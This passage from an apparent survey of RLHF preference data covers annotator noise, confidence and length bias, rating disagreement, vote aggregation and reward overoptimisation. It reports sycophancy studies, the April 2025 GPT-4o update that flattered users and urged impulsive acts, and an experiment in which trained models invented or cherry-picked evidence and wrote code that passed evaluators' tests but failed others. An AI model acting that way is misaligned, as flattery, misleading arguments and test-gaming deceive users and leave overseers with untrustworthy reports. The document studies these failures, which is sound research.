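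In experiments, Liu and colleagues found that finer grades made reward models more accurate, both on data like the training data and on other data. Replacing some of the clear preferences with ties also helped. The theory assumes that the grades are right on average, so this method reduces noise but not bias. If most people call the more confident answer "slightly better", finer grades will measure that bias more precisely but won't remove it.

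Another remedy is to estimate how reliable each annotator is, as Dawid and Skene proposed in a 1979 paper. The program starts with provisional answers, for instance from a majority vote. It estimates each annotator's accuracy against these, gives the more accurate ones more weight, revises the answers, and repeats until little changes. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the two both disagree with the first, the odds that the first is right are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. An annotator who is wrong 90% of the time is just as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, since the program can reverse their answers.

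*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) adapted this approach to programs that learn simple video games and control blood sugar in a simulated diabetes patient. The program estimated its trainers' reliability as it learned and requested feedback on the actions with the most uncertain estimates. It learned faster in most tasks, but the trainers were also simulated. The method can fail badly when people share a mistake. If four annotators out of five often fall for confident wrong answers, the program will underestimate the reliability of the fifth, who does not.

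### Confidence and length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of people rate the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly written by language models, while another group marked specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

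In one study, researchers checked annotators' attention by including some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the truth of a statement does not depend on the question. They had probably formed a low opinion of the whole answer and assumed it had other faults.

To test the effect of tone, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, then checked 300 of the answers for errors themselves. The annotators missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They also thought the answers that sounded unsure had more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The unsure answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

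Confidence and overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation alone does not show that tone raised the ratings. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is more direct evidence, although they acknowledge that these checks were not strictly unbiased. The researchers also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more confident than Cohere's Command model at the same quality rating. This is only weak evidence that RLHF was the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that later training makes false answers more confident.

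Long answers seem to have a similar appeal. Hosking and colleagues cite research by Kabir and colleagues (2023) in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute the preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style.

Noise in the labels can strengthen the tendency to reward longer answers. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. Labels that are half reversed contain no information about which answer people prefer, so the annotators cannot have caused the increase.

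Length is the easier bias to correct, because a program can count words. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, adjusted their comparisons of summaries for length. The effect of a confident tone is harder to correct. Asking annotators a separate question about accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because tone affected their answers to that question. Careful expert judges are more promising, since the researchers' own checks found errors that the crowdworkers had missed. The researchers did not test whether training on expert judgements would produce a more accurate model.

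### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, especially by agreeing with them when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

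The team then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views consistently had one of the strongest effects, but people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

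Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. They used an AI grader that matched human judgements on about 92% of test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

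| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is fairly weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, is the large exception. Community Alignment's annotators, who come from five countries, slightly preferred the less agreeable answers to invalid moral claims.

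Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest why people might be poor judges of answers to their own questions. Someone with a mistaken belief is likely both to put it in the prompt and to prefer the answer that confirms it. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in models, topics and instructions.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose a user makes a false claim and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time. If people choose agreeing answers over corrections 62% of the time, the reward model scores the agreeing answers half a point higher. RLHF then raises the rate of agreement to 29%, by the earlier formula for the best policy, when β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 1. The rate rises to 97% when β is 0.1.

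Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement with a false claim more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β), where r is an answer's score, is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. When β is small, the highest scores dominate this average, so whether training raises or lowers the rate of agreement can depend on β. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time before training. Every correction scores 1, nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth scores 2 because it is unusually charming. With β at 1, training lowers the rate of agreement to 13%. With β at 0.1, training raises it to more than 99%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are charming ones.

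To see how often this might happen, the team took a set of prompts in which the user was wrong, collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with the user, and the increase grew with the number of answers to pick from. On the other prompts, the same procedure made the model more truthful.

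Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate. In the first example above, it is half a point, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. They did not train a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a program that reliably detects false claims and answers that endorse them, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

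Some evidence already supports a simpler method. Sharma and colleagues took the reward model used to train Claude 2 and added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. It then selected more truthful answers than it did without the request.

Written rubrics for AI judges can help or harm, depending on their criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, including empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised these values and, for comparison, with rubrics that played them down. Emphasising them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points, whereas values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, a rubric that rewards "supportiveness" without mentioning accuracy could introduce a bias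 that the annotators did not have.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

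OpenAI attributes part of the problem to users' ratings. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says that they can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes included how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. This was an early assessment of changes made at the same time, so it does not establish how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said more generally that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

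User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check their impression. It released the model because of the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases because of testers' concerns, even when the metrics look good.

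Experiments with other models support the idea that users' ratings can reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured how often GPT-5.4-mini was right when a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. It was right 82% of the time when instructed to be objective, 60% with no special instructions, and 9% when instructed to be very agreeable.

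About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one version of the model or used it to improve their emails. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They rated the very agreeable version no higher than the ordinary one, so more sycophancy did not always improve ratings. The objective version also had little chance to benefit from its accuracy in these tasks, because the policy questions had no agreed answers. A user who lost money by following the agreeable version's bad tax advice might rate it lower.

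### Convincing wrong answers

If annotators cannot tell whether an answer is right, training may teach a model to persuade them instead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. They trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one fitted to judgements of this task and one to general votes from Chatbot Arena. People judged each model's answers from before and after RLHF, with three minutes per question and ten per program. They approved the answers more often after RLHF, although the models had become little or no more accurate.

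| Task | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After training, the question-answering model invented evidence or chose it selectively. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. Its reward had encouraged this, because the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

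Part of this result may come from flaws in the set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories short. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly.

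Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, rerun the programming task or try the task-specific reward. The original study is still good evidence that people can be misled by a model that learned to argue without knowing the answer, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model when the model could find the correct answer.

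### Time, pay and help from AI

The judges in that study also had only three minutes per judgement, which gave them little chance to read the stories. These averaged about 5,000 words or word fragments and would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. A correct judgement earned $3, or at least $60 an hour for someone who was always right, yet more than 40% of judgements of the question-answering models were wrong even before RLHF.

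Many annotators work under time limits for low pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the labour union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. About 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained, and the report also lists unclear evaluation standards as a problem. The survey records workers' own views and did not measure how accurate their labels were, but it suggests that some apparent carelessness comes from how companies organise the work.

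A worker who is short of time may also ask a chatbot which answer is better. Researchers try to prevent or detect this. Naveed and Fain disabled pasting so that participants had to type their own drafts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes asking participants whether they had used outside sources and assuring them that the answer would not affect their pay. A company with thousands of remote contractors has less control. If five annotators copy the choice of the same chatbot, and it is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time and their perfect agreement makes the labels look excellent. The majority vote of five independent annotators, each right 70% of the time, would be right 84% of the time.

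Developers could also give annotators AI help openly, but an assistant that defers to them would be of little use. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers and then pressed them to change their choice. Among the 13 models with a clean test, the median rate of giving in was 91%. An annotator who believed a confident wrong answer could easily get such an assistant to agree.

Automatic warnings can miss misleading answers. Wen and colleagues tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers in their study. Evidence that people can check themselves, such as a quotation from the story or a failing test, may be more useful. The programming judges could already run the code, but they tended to write a few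 easy tests, whereas the official problems came with 34 tests on average. An AI assistant could write harder tests for them.

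## What to do when people disagree

Two annotators can choose different answers without either making a mistake. If one wants a two-line reply and the other wants the reasoning behind it, each vote is information about the person who cast it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends the word "variation" for such cases, because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right.

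In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They had significant preferences for opposite answers in only 11% and 15%. The researchers then read a sample of the disputed pairs and listed the causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. They listed the length of the answers in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in only 14% and 24%. They conclude that most of these disagreements come from individual taste. But they inferred the causes from the answers, and a difference in length may not be what divided the annotators.

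### Asking the same people again

Suppose 60% of the votes on a pair of answers go to the shorter one. Perhaps 60% of people always want short answers and 40% always want long ones, or perhaps everyone wavers and picks the short answer 60% of the time. In both cases, two people chosen at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A developer can tell the cases apart by asking the same people again once they have forgotten their first choices. People with settled tastes will make the same choice again 100% of the time, while people who waver will do so only 52% of the time.

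Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all of these items, and the tasks included deciding whether a message was offensive. Workers contradicted their own first answers 25.8% of the time, and two different workers contradicted each other 33.3% of the time. On these items, inconsistency within individuals was large enough to account for about three quarters of the disagreement between them.

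Choices between chatbot answers can be just as unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

Developers rarely run this test. Abercrombie and colleagues found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported it. Very few of the annotation teams interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) had used it.

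The test shows whether an answer is stable, but not why. Abercrombie and colleagues expected items with stable but differing answers to be matters of opinion, and those with unstable answers to be ambiguous. When two researchers sorted the items by hand, their categories did not match this pattern, and the two often disagreed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out another limit. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will be consistent, but they are answering different questions, so the developer should rewrite the instructions instead of treating the votes as a clash of values.

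Asking annotators for their reasons can help separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators explained their labels on 500 items and later judged their own and each other's explanations. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably found a mistake. This revealed many errors that had looked like legitimate variation. However, reasons are not fully reliable, since most people in Wu's experiment justified a choice they had never made.

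Removing inconsistent annotators has side effects. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent ones did. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because an annotator who gave every request 100 would be perfectly consistent. The team leaves open whether this filtering improves reward models.

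### One score for two groups

Now suppose that the tastes are settled, so 60% of users always choose the short answer and 40% always choose the long one. A developer pools their votes and fits a single Bradley–Terry score. The loss is lowest when the short answer leads by

log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 points

which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. The formula fits the votes perfectly, but the mild preference it describes belongs to nobody. Every user has a strong preference, and the model has learned the average of two opposite ones.

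Training then amplifies this mild preference. If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often and β, the penalty for drifting from it, is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(0.41 / 0.1), or about 58. It writes short answers 98% of the time, so the 40% of users who wanted long ones almost never get them. Raising β to 1 does not solve the problem, because the policy then writes short answers 60% of the time to everyone, and only 52% of answers have the length the user wanted. To do better, the policy needs information about which group each user belongs to. This amounts to 0.97 bits per user, which the pooled votes do not contain.

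*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, because a developer who picks the highest-scoring answer does not use the size of its lead. This makes reward models easier to build, but also means that a 51% majority can have the same effect as a 99% majority.

Reward models often favour one answer more strongly than the annotators' votes justify. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward, a leading public model at the time, on the MultiPref dataset. When annotators agreed on the better answer, the model gave the higher-scoring answer an average 84% chance of being preferred. When most annotators had called the pair a tie, the average was still 76%.

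### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. It can include a user's preferred response length, the annotator's identity or instructions, and the day of the week.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points on average. But mentioning it loses the vote by 80% to 20%, so it scores 1.4 points lower than leaving it out, and training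 teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The votes do not record how much each person cares, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from them, however many there are. They also warn that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

With more than two possible answers, the reward model behaves like a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by their Borda count:

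Borda count of A = average chance that A beats another answer

This rule can reject an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative. Suppose the developer adds a rambling answer to the comparisons. The 60% rank the answers short, long, rambling, and the 40% rank them long, rambling, short. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. The long answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the rambling one every time, so its count is 70%. The long answer now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their preference between it and the short answer.

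Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out when the Bradley–Terry model can describe people's choices exactly. Each answer must have a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B are h(A) / h(B). The odds along a chain then multiply, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. The three answers above break this rule. The short answer usually beats the long one, and the long one always beats the rambling one, but the short one beats the rambling one only 60% of the time.

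When no set of scores fits people's preferences exactly, training finds the closest approximation. The error on each pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probabilities, here the real chance that one option beats the other and the predicted chance. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training weights each pair's error by how often the pair appears in the data. The developer's choice of pairs can therefore determine which option scores highest.

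| Comparison | Real choices | Fitted, all pairs equally common | Fitted, 80% of comparisons between short and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short beats long | 60% | 42% | 57% |
| Short beats rambling | 60% | 78% | 82% |
| Long beats rambling | 100% | 82% | 78% |

The same people with the same tastes produce a model that favours long answers in one case and short answers in the other.

The formula can fit well even when the scores don't reflect what people want. Pukdee and colleagues show that it always fits if the preferred answers come from one source and the rejected answers come independently from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. The developers of Olmo 3 built their preference pairs in much this way, always treating a large model's answer as preferred to a small model's. Scores fitted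 to such pairs measure how much an answer resembles the large model's writing.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like short answers claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the long one, the long answer's count would fall from 70% to 40% and the short answer would win. Paid annotators rarely have a motive to do this, but organised users rating a chatbot's political answers might.

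### Whose judgements developers use

When people's preferences differ, the trained model depends on who gives the feedback. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to measure this. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations, many on controversial subjects, with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa.

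Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups of Americans choose one model for everybody. When 100 white people chose, the population as a whole was slightly better served than when a representative 100 chose, but people who were not white were worse off. Participants compared up to four models at a time, and no model was the favourite in more than 45% of the comparisons it appeared in. Picking at random among four would give 25%, so participants still shared a good deal of taste. PRISM's participants were English-speaking online workers, more often white, Western and educated than the world as a whole, so real differences may be larger.

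Developers can also miss preferences because the answers they show people are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. A reply to someone grieving, for example, might appeal to faith or offer secular comfort. The team used two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression.

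People in every country were spread widely across both scales, with the largest number near the middle. Almost all of the 21 language models tested gave secular answers that favoured self-expression, and their English answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The two sets of answers are not fully comparable, because people chose from a list, while the models wrote freely and GPT-4o placed their answers on the scales. GPT-4o was right on 80% to 91% of the test cases.

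Someone who wants a religious answer cannot express that by choosing among four secular ones. In the team's tests, only 15% of ordinary sets of four contained an answer with traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, so the models evidently could write such answers but did not by default. Models trained on the varied sets also learned to favour a chosen value, and won about 70–90% of comparisons with the original model. Training on ordinary sets barely changed them. Because the same GPT-4o judge made the choices for training and scored the results, the tests show that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but they don't show that users would be happier.

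The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how a group divides over a single prompt. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, so researchers can also study what one person wants across many prompts.

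*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) compares language models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The gap between the models and these groups was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it remained when the researchers steered the models towards a particular group. The models reflected the views of people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly.

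*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports a similar test of newer models with the European Social Survey. The models' answers were closest to public opinion in Scandinavia and central Europe and furthest from it in some Balkan and Baltic countries. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, the two extremes, was wider than the gap between groups on any demographic factor, such as age. Part of this difference between countries may come from how people use the answer scale. Claude Opus 4.7 and a large Mistral model tended to pick the midpoint, which brings them closer to populations that avoid strong answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) adds that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answer considerably. These studies do not separate the influence of annotators from that of the text the models learned from.

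### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number. In one version, each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a lead, measured in units of spread, into a probability. If A leads by one point and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both spreads are 3, A wins only 59% of the time. A wide spread warns the developer that something unrecorded is affecting the votes.

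They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, which combines votes for the more helpful answer with votes for the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of vote preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model that gave each answer a distribution of scores did so on 32% when the team compared average scores, but on only 13% when they judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. The distributions therefore helped only when the team used them to judge answers cautiously. With either method, the model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was two points below the ordinary model's.

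Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict distributions, using every annotator's vote instead of only the majority's. These models were much better at identifying the pairs that annotators disagreed on.

A developer cannot tell from the distribution of votes which group the current user belongs to. The distribution may not even show that there are groups, because with one anonymous vote per person, it looks the same whether people have settled but different tastes or each person wavers. The developer still has to decide whether to serve the average user, the majority or the worst-off.

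### Personal reward models

A developer can instead learn a separate score for each user, or for each group of similar users. In the example of short and long answers, this takes very little feedback. If a new user has a 40% chance of wanting long answers, and their choices reflect their real taste 84% of the time, one vote for a long answer raises that chance to 78%, and a second such vote raises it to 95%. Asking the user which they want would be faster still, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that AI judges in a common benchmark unfairly penalised models for asking such questions.

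Ghafouri and colleagues object that a personal model is only worth building if the person has a stable preference. Otherwise the model is fitted to moods and accidents of wording. The method could also strengthen sycophancy, since a user who enjoys agreement will reward it. Some choices also affect other people. A chatbot should not help with a weapon just because the user wants it to.

### Voting and deliberation

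For decisions that must apply to everyone, developers could choose a voting rule deliberately rather than adopt the Borda count by accident. They could, for example, pick the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. With the three answers above, the short answer wins under this rule whether or not the rambling one is on the list. But there may be no Condorcet winner. If three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes the further difficulty that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless variations of an answer. Head-to-head voting also ignores how much people care, so it would still leave out the Pell Grant.

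Deliberation is meant to address this by having people discuss a question before they decide. Wealthy students who heard what the grant meant to others might vote to include it. Kirk and colleagues note that groups may reach different conclusions from people who give feedback alone. But a panel can discuss only a few questions, and its conclusions may depend on who attends and who speaks most persuasively.

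### Principles chosen by the public

If a panel produces general principles, an AI judge can apply them to any number of answers. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project (2023) used public input in this way. But people agree most easily on the principles that resolve the fewest disagreements. PRISM's participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little variation. When they were asked whether a model should reflect their own values, their ratings averaged 54 and varied widely. Similarly, both groups in the example of short and long answers could endorse "be as brief as the question allows" and still disagree about every answer.

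People also do not always judge by the principles they state. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants said which qualities mattered to them in a language model. These statements correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. The conversations may have raised different issues, but either way, a developer who trained a model on the stated principles could not assume that the same people would like the result.

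## Whether the gains carry over to cases the feedback did not cover

People judge only a small part of what a trained model will do. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a popular chatbot receives far more than that in a day. The feedback distribution is the range of situations and outputs that people judged. A model can end up outside it because users send new kinds of prompt, training changes the model's answers, or a task is too hard for the annotators. In each case, a reward model that fits its data well can still be wrong, but for a different reason.

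### Why a good fit is not enough

A reward model can fail on new prompts because several rules can fit the same comparisons. Suppose a developer collects comparisons only on cooking questions, where people always prefer the answer with more exact quantities. If that answer is also the longer one in 95% of pairs, a reward model that measures only length will predict 95% of people's choices. It will do just as well on cooking questions that the developer held back for testing. On legal questions, where length and exactness may be unrelated, its accuracy could fall to 50%.

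New outputs cause errors even when the prompts stay the same, because training selects for answers that score highly. Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one answer in 1,000. A check of 300 random answers has a 74% chance of including no overrated answers. But if the policy generates 1,000 answers and we keep the one the reward model scores highest, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and we will usually keep an overrated one if so.

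When a task is too hard for the judges, some of their labels are wrong. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people with three minutes to check an answer about a long story approved many wrong ones. A reward model that predicted those approvals perfectly would have learned to recognise what looks right to a person after three minutes of checking. More labels from the same judges would not fix this, and testing the model on their labels would not reveal it.

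### A gold model in place of people

Detecting when further training starts to make answers worse takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels, and then optimised a policy against each proxy.

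The proxy's score rose as optimisation continued, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This happened both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

The team measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm in the RLHF penalty for drifting. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

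best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting model scores zero, and one point equals one standard deviation of the gold scores. The constants a and b differ between methods and between proxies. Roughly, a describes how fast the policy improves at first, and b describes how fast the proxy becomes misleading as the policy moves away from the starting model.

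With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, the best of 16 answers scores 0.90, the best of about 150 scores 1.00, and the best of 60,000 scores only 0.66. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but they tested one on new data. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

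Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus random noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that the proxy scores two points above average is then, on average, one point above average in gold score. The proxy overstates the gain by a factor of two, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. For the gold score to fall, the relationship between the two scores has to change. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra words have stopped helping.

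Above about 2,000 comparisons, each increase in data improved the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the team found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The extra comparisons had to be new, since four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one. A single pass over four times as much data gave a much better score.

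A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance from the start. The penalty for drifting is widely used, but it only acted like stopping the training early. At any given distance, a policy trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as one trained without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

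The experiment's main weakness is its assumption that the gold model, which was trained on the judgements of InstructGPT's contractors, is always right. The measured damage therefore excludes any difference between those judgements and what people want. A proxy that copied the gold model exactly would show no overoptimisation in this experiment but could still train a sycophantic policy.

### Later work on the same curve

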